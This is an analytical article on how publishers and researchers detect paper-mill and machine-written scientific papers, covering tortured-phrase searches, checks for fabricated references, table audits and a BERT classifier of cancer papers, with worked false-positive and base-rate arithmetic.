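# What paper-mill detection teaches about spotting coordinated AI-generated content

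## What paper mills are and how publishers screen for them

A paper mill is a business that produces research papers in bulk and sells either the papers or authorship spots on them to people who need publications. The name comes from the 1970s, when, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, it meant companies that sold essays and theses to students.

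Over the past decade, journal publishers have hired investigators and built software to separate mill papers from honest ones. Social platforms and government agencies that invite public comments now face a similar problem, because they receive large numbers of texts that appear to come from separate people but may have a single source. That source can use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to word every text differently.

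### What a mill sells, and who buys

A mill may sell a whole manuscript to an existing team or sell places on its author list individually, sometimes after a journal has accepted the paper. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (2024), by Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, describes how some mills also supply peer reviews, handle correspondence after publication and arrange citations to their own papers. Wittau and Seifert's *How to fight fake papers* (2024) explains that the price of a place depends on its position in the list and on how often the journal's articles are cited. In the advertisements analysed in Richardson, Hong and Abalkina's *BuyTheBy* (2026), the median price of a first-author place was 788 US dollars. Mills can sell citations because employers count them as well as papers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills*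 (2026) covers an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles, in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations and few readers.

*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare articles and that AI now writes some of them. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes a current production line that starts from a public database, applies a standard analysis, and adds finished figures and machine-written introductions and discussions. So the data in a mill paper need not be fake, as Mainous points out in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025), and the arithmetic can be correct. The false part of such a paper is the author list, which credits people with work they did not do.

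Buyers mostly want promotion, which often depends on how many papers they have published. *Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan* reports that candidates for medical or dental professorships there once needed five to eight publications and now need 15, with no minimum for the journal's impact factor or rank. In 2020 China banned cash rewards for publishing, but *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* suggests that a national programme for elite universities keeps up the pressure to publish. Reese Richardson, one of the researchers behind *BuyTheBy*, told Dominy (2026) in *Authorship-for-Sale* that other buyers want to support a visa application or get into medical school.

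Nobody knows how many people buy papers. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* (2024), by Chen, Li and colleagues, provides only weak evidence. In their survey of 6,200 medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, using a ghostwriter or being one. But hospital managers passed the questionnaire on to whoever would answer, and the admission rates for all seven kinds of misconduct, from plagiarism to fabricated data, fell between 46.7% and 50.6%. Such different behaviours are unlikely to be equally common, but the rates would look similar if a large group of respondents ticked the same column for every question.

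### From submission to retraction

Ursić, Campbell and Rudan (2026), in *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*, describe five things that can happen to a mill manuscript once it reaches a journal. Editors reject most of them. Some get through because honest reviewers don't read them carefully enough. Some go to reviewers whom the authors suggested and who are really mill staff using invented email addresses. In other cases the mill has influenced or paid the editor, or the journal itself belongs to the operation. Checks on a manuscript's text cannot catch a corrupt editor. *Fake publications in biomedical science* counts at least 12 cases of bribery, ten of them acknowledged by a single publisher that asked to stay anonymous.

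Publishers therefore screen at several points. Screening here means an automated first pass that flags items for a person to examine; a flag does not establish fraud. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), commissioned by STM, a trade association of publishers, describes four checkpoints. At submission, software examines email addresses, author identifiers, references, text, images and signs of coordination with other submissions. During peer review, staff watch for reviewers who behave oddly. Before acceptance, they check that the review had substance and look at what changed in revision. After publication, they follow up complaints from readers, many of whom post on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

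The later checkpoints exist because some evidence appears late. For example, a mill that sells author places after submission leaves nothing to find in the first version. Ursić and colleagues' journal now treats requests to add a new first or last author after submission with extreme caution and generally declines them. Adding an author in the middle of the list can be legitimate, for instance when reviewers demanded an analysis that the original team could not do.

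It is hard to tell from outside how well this screening works. Mainous reports that at the publisher Frontiers, the AIRA system helps with 60 checks before peer review, and integrity staff made more than half of all rejections in 2024. These figures show how much screening Frontiers does, but not how accurate it is. STM's report, based on interviews with 18 people at 13 organisations, gives no error rates, but it acknowledges that false alarms remain a problem and that too many of them create unsustainable workloads.

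When a paper is flagged, an investigation follows. In paper-mill cases, unlike ordinary misconduct cases, the evidence often comes from comparing papers. A stock phrase or a familiar-looking figure has a plausible excuse in any one paper, but the same excuse is hard to believe from thirty groups of authors. In *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members publish more than 14,500 journals, therefore advises editors to investigate such papers as a batch. It also advises them to write to each group of authors separately and not to reveal which indicators raised suspicion, since mills would use the information. Frontiers keeps its signals secret for the same reason, but this secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing them.

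In COPE's view, an editor can reject a paper, or retract a published one, without proof that a mill wrote it. Patterns across a batch are often enough to destroy the editor's trust in the content, and that loss of trust justifies either step. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the article. If doubt remains, an editor can publish an expression of concern to warn readers in the meantime. COPE tells editors to leave the words "paper mill" out of retraction notices and not to imply that any individual is guilty unless an institution has investigated.

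Publishers retract in bulk (Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, according to Chemistry World), and COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, has acknowledged that authors with no part in the fraud sometimes lose their papers in a mass retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now recommends offering such authors a fresh review before the retraction notices appear. Even a retraction, the system's firmest verdict, is a judgement about whether readers can trust a paper, so anyone who uses retracted papers as a sample of known fraud will include some that weren't fraudulent.

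### What the tools look for

One kind of signal is wording. For example, tools search for "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms that *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* describes as a way to mask plagiarism. Another is duplicated text or images, although COPE's *Potential “paper mills” and what to do about them* warns that a mill can defeat text matching by copying from a translated article. Surges in volume can also indicate a mill. One publisher in STM's report saw submissions that used a particular type of public dataset climb within a short time. A fourth kind is links between people, including who writes with whom, who cites whom, and unlikely collaborations, such as an oncologist and an oceanographer writing about astronomy together. Sellers' advertisements provide evidence too. Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening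 Pandora's box*, matched titles on offer in social media channels to papers in published conference proceedings.

Some of these signals lose their usefulness faster than others. A language model can replace a tortured phrase with fluent English in a second, but it cannot give a buyer ten years of plausible collaborators. In an interview with Dominy, Leslie McIntosh of the research-data company Digital Science compares the problem to art forgery, where copying the painting is easier than faking the record of who owned it.

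### Machine-written, coordinated, deceptive

Discussions of fake content tend to conflate whether a machine wrote an item, whether someone coordinated it with other items that look independent, and whether it deceives anyone. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

AI use, coordination and deception can occur separately. A researcher might run her own study, write it up in her second language, have a chatbot rewrite the draft and say so in the paper. A machine wrote much of that text, but nobody coordinated or concealed anything. When an association openly asks its members to send a regulator the same letter, the letters are coordinated but honest. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, does not treat such letters as abuse. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021)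 recommends that agencies encourage these groups to file one comment with many signatures. An old example of deception alone, cited by Wittau and Seifert, is Andrew Wakefield's study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, a fraud that involved neither a mill nor a language model.

The distinction matters because each tool helps answer at most one of the questions. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote or rewrote a text, address the first. Duplicate checks and network analysis address the second. The third usually depends on facts outside the text, such as who did the experiment or whether the person named as author agreed to be listed. Mills were coordinated and deceptive for years before language models could write a paper, and even a perfect AI-text detector would have found none of the papers they produced then.

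COPE's current retraction guidelines list undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation. In a journal that follows them, an author who hides their use of a chatbot has deceived the editor, even if every result is sound. This depends on a duty to disclose, which journals can impose on authors but which someone who posts an opinion online does not normally have.

### How often a flag is right

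Four quantities describe a screening tool at work. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of good items that it leaves unflagged, so one minus specificity is the false positive rate. The base rate is the share of bad items among everything screened. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, and it is the number that an editor with a flagged manuscript on the desk actually needs. It follows from the other three:

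$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Suppose a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 20,000 items in each of two places. In the first place 10% of the items are bad, and in the second 0.5% are.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
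| Bad items | 2,000 | 100 |
| Bad items flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Good items | 18,000 | 19,900 |
| Good items flagged | 900 | 995 |
| PPV | 1,800 of 2,700, or 67% | 90 of 1,085, or 8% |

The tool is the same in both columns. In the first, two in three flags are correct, so reading every flagged paper is a good use of a team's time. In the second, eleven in twelve flags fall on honest people. Having a person check each flag would waste a lot of work, but rejecting or deleting everything flagged would penalize 995 honest people to stop 90 dishonest ones.

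Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even a tool that caught all 100 bad items in the second setting would have a PPV of only 9%. To get back to 67% with the original sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.8%. Adding a second, different tool can provide part of that improvement. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, requiring both flags would leave 81 bad items and about 50 good ones, a PPV of 62%. The two tools together would miss 19 bad items, compared with ten for one tool. This arithmetic supports the advice in Dominy's article to act on a succession of red flags and never on one. However, the errors may not be independent, since two tools that both react to stilted English will flag the same honest authors.

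In practice the base rate is a guess. Byrne and colleagues note that estimates for journal submissions have run from 2% to 46%. Sensitivity is uncertain too, because testers can measure it only on known mill papers. The STM Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share, handles about 125,000 papers a month and detects an estimated 1,000 suspect ones, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. At that volume, the invented tool would flag around 6,000 honest papers a month.

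### Public comments and social platforms

When a US agency proposes a rule, the law generally requires it to accept written comments from interested people, consider every relevant one and publish them in a docket, the public file of the proceeding. A contested rule can draw millions of comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) sorts the troublesome ones into mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, which roughly correspond to coordination, machine authorship and deception. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* quotes ACUS's observation that some agencies have encountered all three, "sometimes in the same rulemaking". Social platforms have the same mixture, with accounts in place of authors. The usual worry there is astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as the independent opinion of many people.

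Screeners have less to work with in rulemaking dockets and on online platforms than at a journal. A comment or post may be only a few sentences long, with no references, figures or data to check. Identity checks are weaker, and often there is no employer to write to. Neither setting has an equivalent of the retraction notice, so there is no comparable public record of past cases to learn from or test tools on. Conduct that would be suspicious in a journal is also often a right in these settings. People may generally comment on a proposed rule without giving their names, many platforms accept pseudonyms, and citizens in both places are free to organise and to repeat one another word for word. Near-duplicates, items that copy another with small changes, are a reason to investigate research papers, but in a docket they may simply come from a well-run campaign, and the agency still has to consider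 what they say.

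## Fixed-phrase searches: the Problematic Paper Screener

One way to find a mill's papers is to search for words that only its production method would leave behind. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé, two French computer scientists, and Alexander Magazinov, a mathematician, built the Problematic Paper Screener, which does this across most of the published literature. They keep a list of fingerprints, each a word sequence typical of a particular writing program, and search for them in Dimensions, a database of about 130 million scientific articles. Matching papers go on a public list for anyone to examine.

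### SCIgen and the text spinners

SCIgen is the easiest program to detect. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in 2005 as a spoof, and some researchers have since passed off its nonsense as their own papers. SCIgen picks sentence frames at random from a fixed set and fills their gaps with random jargon. Its papers therefore differ, but the words of the frames never change. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) gives the example "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done". A search for enough of these phrases will find almost any SCIgen paper whose author didn't edit the text. The screener listed 264 such papers in October 2021, and *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) puts the number at more than 280 in January 2025. The small increase suggests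 that the search had already found most of them and that few people still use the program.

Disguised plagiarism is far more common. To get a copied passage past journals' text-matching software, a plagiarist can run it through a text spinner, a website that replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Because the spinner works word by word, it also rewrites technical terms that have no synonyms. "Signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor", and "ant colony", the name of an optimisation method, becomes "subterranean insect state". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave these substitutes their name in *Tortured phrases*. They found the first ones by chance and used those to find more.

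In May 2021 the team searched for 30 tortured phrases, and the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching articles. The matches led the team to check how quickly the journal accepted papers. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in the 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in those of early 2021. A phrase search alone could not have revealed a problem with the journal's reviewing.

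The 2021 paper suggested that language models might have produced the phrases. Cabanac no longer thinks so. According to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases*, he could reproduce the phrases in one 2022 paper with a spinner called Spinbot but not with language models. The publisher Sage had blamed a language model in its retraction notice for that paper, and it corrected the notice in January 2026.

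### More phrases and a stricter rule

In October 2021 the screener searched for 276 tortured phrases and listed 1,694 papers that contained them. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that by 2025 it had more than 7,000 phrases to run against the 130 million articles. By February 2026 it had more than 8,000. Volunteers suggest new phrases. According to the screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, administrators add those with a low false positive rate, and a query can match a phrase's words anywhere within a five-word window, which catches variants.

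A single tortured phrase is weak evidence. "Enormous information" is a spinner's version of "big data", but a person might also write it innocently, so the screener requires more than one match in the same paper (the threshold was two in 2022). *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) reported that more than 1,500 of the nearly 6 million articles published in 2021 met the threshold, and that at least 98% of such papers were confirmed on reassessment as plagiarism. If so, the search wrongly flagged about 30 articles in 6 million, which is few enough for it to work at a base rate of roughly one in 4,000. A tool with a specificity of 95% would have wrongly flagged about 300,000 articles in the same year.

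The rule has since become stricter. In June 2026 the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page listed papers with at least five phrases, or with at least one "obvious" phrase such as "sign to clamor". These made up 3% of all papers with any match. The 98% figure comes from the older rule and a much shorter list of phrases, so it may not describe today's tool. Sensitivity is unknown under either rule, because nobody has counted the spun papers whose phrases are missing from the list.

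After the search, a person has to judge the phrases in context. Volunteers do this and post their findings on PubPeer. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about tortured phrases in visualisation research, predicts that the screener will flag the article itself and that a human will clear it. Checking is slow. In October 2021 users had confirmed 744 of the 2,088 suspect papers on the screener's lists and had yet to check the rest. Publishers are slower still. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) counted more than 18,000 papers with at least five phrases, of which publishers had retracted only 2,900. Retractions continue, and Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing withdrew nearly 100 conference papers, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices".

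Clausse and colleagues have built a version of the screener that publishers can run on incoming manuscripts without a subscription to Dimensions. It uses regular expressions, patterns that a program matches against a paper's text. They tested it on articles that Hindawi published between 2020 and 2022. The new version flagged 2,455 articles and the original flagged about 3,400. Both flagged 1,948 of the same articles, an overlap of 58%. The team checked 200 results by hand. In 100 of them, both versions had found listed phrases. Another 48 were false positives, which the team traced to faulty queries and to the way the database indexes special characters and figures. The other 52 were false negatives, partly because the new version skips figures, tables and reference lists.

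These results aren't directly comparable with the older figure of 98%, which looks much better. They measure whether a listed phrase occurs in the text, while the older figure concerns whether the paper is plagiarised. They also come from the top 200 results, not a random sample. They do show that an indexing error can put an innocent paper on the list, and that someone has to open the paper to detect the error.

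### Why false accusations are rare and why the searches expire

Tortured phrases are good evidence because a researcher has almost no innocent way to produce several of them. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* points out that scientists who write in a second language may produce clumsy sentences, but they know the terms of their own field. The screener therefore avoids flagging people for writing in a second language, an error that statistical detectors of AI writing are prone to. Cabanac has told Retraction Watch how authors defend the phrases. Some say that the phrases already exist in the literature, and some that they reflect regional style. Others say that such replacements are effective for "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature", which comes close to admitting that they were meant to hide copying.

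A match does not show who used the spinner. It may have been a mill or, as Cabanac and colleagues suspected in some cases, a lone author padding a manuscript.

The searches detect only one kind of tool, which makes them precise but also means they stop working once people paraphrase with language models instead. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* predicted in 2023 that language models would take over the production of fake papers and so eliminate most tortured phrases. The screener's list is also public, so a mill that still uses a spinner can check its manuscripts against it before submitting them.

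A decline in tortured phrases in new papers seems likely, but nobody has yet demonstrated one. The yearly counts in Hautemulle's article rise from 416 papers in 2018 to more than 1,500 in 2021, but they end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Clausse and colleagues found that flagged Hindawi articles peaked in 2020 to 2022, which fits a later decline. However, Hindawi retracted thousands of papers in 2023, and several large publishers now screen for tortured phrases, so a drop could reflect better filtering. In February 2026, Cabanac was still speaking of more papers appearing with such phrases, and he thought language models might one day pick them up from the literature. Recent retractions can't be used to measure the current trend, because they can come years after publication. For example, the paper in Sage's corrected notice came out in February 2022, and Sage retracted it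 in October 2025.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

Newer searches look for traces of language models. The simplest trace is a chatbot's remark to its user that an author has pasted into a paper along with the text. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as an AI language model", read every result and analysed the first 500 suspect articles and conference papers. Almost half referred to the date when the model's knowledge ended, and nearly a third contained "Certainly, here is" or something similar. Reading each result was necessary because the phrases have legitimate uses. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* found that some of the examples people had shared online came from research about AI models.

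Once a reader has excluded such cases, a forgotten chatbot remark is one of the strongest textual clues. In CNRS's *Quand l'IA menace l'édifice des connaissances scientifiques*, Cabanac calls it a smoking gun and says he relies on these traces because AI text is otherwise hard to tell from human text. The remark shows that someone pasted in a machine's answer and that no author read the result carefully, but it doesn't show that the data are false or that anybody bought the paper.

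The weakness of this search is its sensitivity, which must be very low. Nobody can calculate it, because there is no way to count the papers whose authors deleted the chatbot's remark. By January 2025 the screener had found just over 70 papers with chatbot remarks, compared with nearly 19,000 with at least five tortured phrases.

### References to works that do not exist

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it may combine real author names with a plausible title and journal to cite a work that nobody published. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for computer science references. Depending on the model, 14% to 95% of the references were invalid.

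They also built a checker and ran it on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. It extracts each title, searches for it in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and flags the reference if no title it finds is more than 90% similar. It flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking by hand. Of these, 51.4% were real works, 19.4% pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were invalid, which gives the checker a positive predictive value (PPV) of 29%.

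Xu and colleagues examined 400 references that the checker had passed, to estimate how many bad ones it had missed, and found no invalid ones. But with that result, the error rate could still be up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed references among 2.2 million.

An invalid reference may also be an honest mistake. Sixteen of the papers cited a well-known work under the same wrong title, possibly because the citation button on a conference website supplied it. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. If ordinary mistakes continued at the 2020–2024 rate, they would explain more than half of the affected papers in 2025.

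Ready-made checkers can be much worse. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references and missed between 1 and 15 of the 33 bad ones. The usual causes were misread PDFs and works missing from the tools' databases. If the same error rates held at a base rate of 0.39%, a recent estimate for arXiv preprints, fewer than one in a hundred of any tool's flags would be correct. *GhostCite*'s checker did better because it searched more widely before flagging anything. But even careful screening produces many false leads. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30 fabricated references.

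Despite these error rates, the increase in fabricated references is real, because studies using different methods all found it. The 0.39% comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measures the share of references that match no known work, subtracts the share that matched nothing before language models came into use, and attributes the excess to the models. This method doesn't require judging individual references. The paper estimates that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. An audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, checked references against their identification numbers. It found that about one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and about one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 affected papers at computational linguistics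 conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

Most of these non-existent references probably don't come from mills. Zhao and colleagues found the excess spread across many papers with a few non-existent references each, while papers where half or more of the references matched nothing had become only slightly more common. That pattern fits authors who accept a model's suggestions without checking them, so a non-existent reference is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence of a mill.

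### Implausible tables

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) look for fabrication in a paper's results. They argue that a language model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels but has to invent the numbers, which would normally come from an experiment. Their main measure uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. They calculate it once for the table's words with the numbers masked and once for its digits alone, and treat an unusually large gap between the two as suspicious. They also check for repeated values and smooth rises or falls, which are more common in invented tables than in real ones.

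Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 976 natural language processing papers with invented results, and collected 1,012 human papers from the same field. They trained a classifier on part of this set and tested it on the rest, where it caught 93.3% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the human ones. On papers from the newer GPT-5.2, it caught only 21.8%, with the same false positive rate. If one paper in ten were fabricated, 66% of the papers it flagged would be fabrications if they came from GPT-4o, but only 31% if they came from GPT-5.2. The researchers generated all the fabricated papers with their own prompts, so the classifier's performance on real mill papers is unknown. They recommend the method for choosing which papers to check by hand and warn against treating a flag as evidence of misconduct.

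### What it costs to avoid detection

A mill can remove a chatbot's remark by reading the text once, and can avoid tortured phrases by switching from a spinner to a language model. Removing fabricated references takes slightly longer because someone has to look up each title, but mills can use the same checkers as editors. Finding a real work that supports the sentence is harder, although a mill may not care whether the work supports it.

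Fabricated numbers are harder to disguise, because changing digits by hand is unlikely to make a table look like the result of an experiment. A forger could instead have a language model write a program that simulates raw data and calculates the table from them, which would make the figures consistent with one another. That is more work than deleting a sentence but far less than running the experiment. The GPT-5.2 result also suggests that newer models may produce more convincing numbers without extra effort from the forger.

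### What the method needs

A fixed-phrase search works only when many people use the same tool and it leaves the same trace each time. An odd phrase in one paper reworded by that tool can then lead to hundreds of others. Far more people use a popular chatbot than ever used Spinbot, but the chatbot's wording varies from one request to the next, and its typical phrases change with each new version.

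The search also depends on text staying public. When a volunteer notices a new phrase today, the screener can look for it in papers from 2018, and the mill that sold them can't edit them. The tortured-phrase list can therefore keep growing even if nobody uses a spinner again. Researchers can also search the public comments in a regulator's docket years later, and comments generated from sentence templates have fixed wording much like SCIgen's. But a social media post may be deleted before anyone knows which phrase to look for.

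## A classifier trained on retracted papers: the 2026 cancer study

A fixed-phrase search can start only after somebody has noticed an odd phrase. A machine-learning classifier can instead learn differences in wording from known mill papers and papers that researchers believe to be honest. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained such a classifier and ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged almost one in ten. How many of those came from mills depends mainly on how often the classifier flags honest papers, which the team tested on an unusual selection of them.

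### How the classifier works

Mills tend to reuse prepared sentences and change only the gene, the drug or the type of cancer. Scancar and colleagues expected these templates to leave traces in titles and abstracts, which are free to read even when the full paper is behind a paywall.

The team took its examples of mill papers from the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 entries in June 2025. Of these, 5,657 were retractions tagged "Paper Mill" and listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The team kept the 2,202 that were about cancer and whose original abstract was still available, then added 2,202 control papers that it presumed to be genuine.

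The classifier is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which converts text into numbers that a program can use to sort it. Scancar and colleagues split every title and abstract into sentences, gave each sentence the label of the paper it came from, and trained BERT to predict the labels. For a new paper, the classifier estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill paper, averages the estimates, and flags the paper if the average passes a threshold. The team chose the threshold to keep false positives low, which meant missing more mill papers.

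Any cancer researcher might write many of the sentences in a mill abstract, so a single sentence is weak evidence. Averaging across ten or fifteen sentences makes a slight tendency detectable. But nobody can tell which features of the text produced the score, so an editor can't check it the way they could check a list of tortured phrases.

### Results on known cases

The team first tested the classifier on 551 papers held out of training. It caught 239 of the 276 mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and cleared 263 of the 275 controls, a specificity of 96%. For an external test, they used 3,100 new controls and 3,094 suspected mill papers from lists that volunteers had compiled after finding manipulated images. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity rose to 99%. The external test is more informative about mill papers because the volunteers had relied on images, while the classifier used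 only text.

Barnett, who co-wrote the study, described the tool to his university's news service, QUT (2026), as "a scientific spam filter". The same article reports a 91% success rate in identifying suspicious papers, but that figure is the share of all papers the classifier sorted correctly in an internal test where half were mill papers. It caught 87% of the mill papers.

The team also tried the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found problems with reagents, the materials used in an experiment. Some papers named a laboratory cell line that nobody can trace. Others gave a DNA or RNA sequence that does not match the stated gene. Mills often make such mistakes, though honest laboratories make them too. The classifier flagged 630 of the papers (72%) without any information about the reagents.

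This result is weaker support than it looks, because papers that use cell lines and gene sequences are laboratory studies, which the classifier already flags more often than other cancer research. To interpret the 72%, readers would need to know how often the classifier flags papers with correct reagents from the same field and countries.

### What the classifier flagged

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 original cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and the classifier flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, peaking in 2022 and then declining slightly. The share was lower in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, but it rose there too, and in 2022 the classifier flagged 3,383 of the 28,991 papers in those journals (nearly 12%).

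The share of papers flagged varied widely by country, topic and publisher. The classifier flagged 177,907 of the 497,672 papers whose first author worked at a Chinese institution, or 36%, and these made up about two thirds of all flagged papers. The share was 20% for Iran, 16% for Saudi Arabia and 2% for the United States. It was above 20% for gastric and bone cancer, and below 2% for epidemiology and health policy. It was 67% at one publisher, Verduci Editore, and near 10% at the largest publishers.

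### From flags to an estimate of mill papers

The flagged share is not the share of mill papers. It leaves out the mill papers that the classifier missed and includes the honest ones that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

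$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the unrounded error rates from the external test, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 99.13%, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.0987 + 0.9913 - 1}{0.8720 + 0.9913 - 1} = \frac{0.0900}{0.8633} = 0.104$$

So about 10.4% of cancer papers would come from mills. The positive predictive value (PPV) is then 0.872 × 0.104 / 0.0987, or 92%.

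Both answers depend on specificity. The table repeats the calculation with the internal test's error rates, and then with specificity two percentage points lower than in each test, because the classifier may wrongly flag ordinary papers more often than it did the controls.

| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External test | 87.2% | 99.1% | 10.4% | 92% |
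| External test, specificity two points lower | 87.2% | 97.1% | 8.3% | 73% |
| Internal test | 86.6% | 95.6% | 6.7% | 59% |
| Internal test, specificity two points lower | 86.6% | 93.6% | 4.4% | 38% |

The number of genuine papers wrongly flagged rises from about 21,000 in the top row to about 161,000 in the bottom row. Each percentage point drop in specificity adds about 24,000 false positives.

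Scancar and colleagues give a PPV of about 70%, assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from mills and that the classifier performs as it did in the internal test. Together, those assumptions imply that it would flag more than 12% of papers, but it flagged 9.87% in the screen. If mills instead produced 3% of cancer papers, which is an earlier estimate for biology and medicine, specificity would have to be about 92.5% to match that result, and only about a quarter of flagged papers would come from mills.

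Sensitivity may also be lower in practice, because the known mill papers are the ones that somebody caught. If the classifier finds only 60% of mill papers, the true share in the top row rises from 10% to 15%, but the PPV stays at about 92%. Uncertainty about sensitivity therefore mostly affects the estimate of how many mill papers exist, while specificity matters more to an author whose paper the classifier has flagged.

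### The choice of controls

Scancar and colleagues chose control papers that were very unlikely to come from a mill, because a random sample of cancer papers would have included undetected mill products and trained the classifier to treat them as genuine. A third of the controls came from institutions in Sweden, Norway and Finland, which had no paper-mill retractions on record. Another third came from four prestigious journals: *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*. To keep the classifier from learning to recognise Chinese authors' English instead of mill papers, the team added 600 of the most cited Taiwanese cancer papers and 101 papers that researchers at Chinese institutions had published in the same four journals. They also removed any control with an integrity complaint on PubPeer.

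This collection lacks ordinary honest papers. A competent but unexciting study of a gene in liver cancer, written at a Chinese hospital and published in a middling journal, resembles the mill papers in country, topic and probably English style, but resembles none of the controls. Nothing in the training penalized the classifier for treating those features as signs of a mill. The external test could not show whether it did, because the test's controls came only from the Nordic countries and the four journals.

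Scancar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias against Chinese writing but think the classifier's errors are evidence against it. First authors in China accounted for 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all papers in the two validation sets. They reason that a classifier biased against Chinese writing should not miss so many Chinese papers. The comparison is misleading because half of the validation papers were controls, which can't be missed mill papers, and very few of the controls were Chinese. For the overall share to be 47%, roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese, so a 90% share among the misses is about what one would expect if country made no difference. The low number of false positives doesn't rule out bias either, since there were hardly any honest Chinese papers to flag.

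The screen itself provides some better evidence. The classifier flagged only 2% of American cancer papers, so it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 2% of the honest ones. In the early 2000s it flagged about 1% of papers from all countries. Most of these papers appeared in ordinary journals, so the classifier does more than separate prestigious journals from the rest. With flag rates this low, specificity can't be two points lower everywhere. If the average is that much lower, the extra errors must be concentrated in particular groups. If they all fell on Chinese papers, the classifier would be wrongly flagging about one in seven honest Chinese papers.

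An error rate that high is possible. The classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls in the internal test but only 27 of 3,100 in the external one, too large a difference to be chance. The obvious difference between the two groups is that more than a quarter of the internal controls were Taiwanese papers, and the external set had no comparable group. If the classifier did as well on the other internal controls as on the external ones, about ten of its 12 errors were among some 75 Taiwanese papers, which is also about one in seven. This is a guess based on a dozen papers, and highly cited Taiwanese research is not the same as ordinary Chinese research. But it suggests that the second row of the table is at least as good a guide as the first.

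Even with errors on that scale, about 29% of Chinese cancer papers would come from mills. The study's main finding would still hold, but its list would include some 50,000 honest Chinese papers. AI-text detectors are similarly biased against people who write in a second language, though here the bias may come from topic and country as well as from English.

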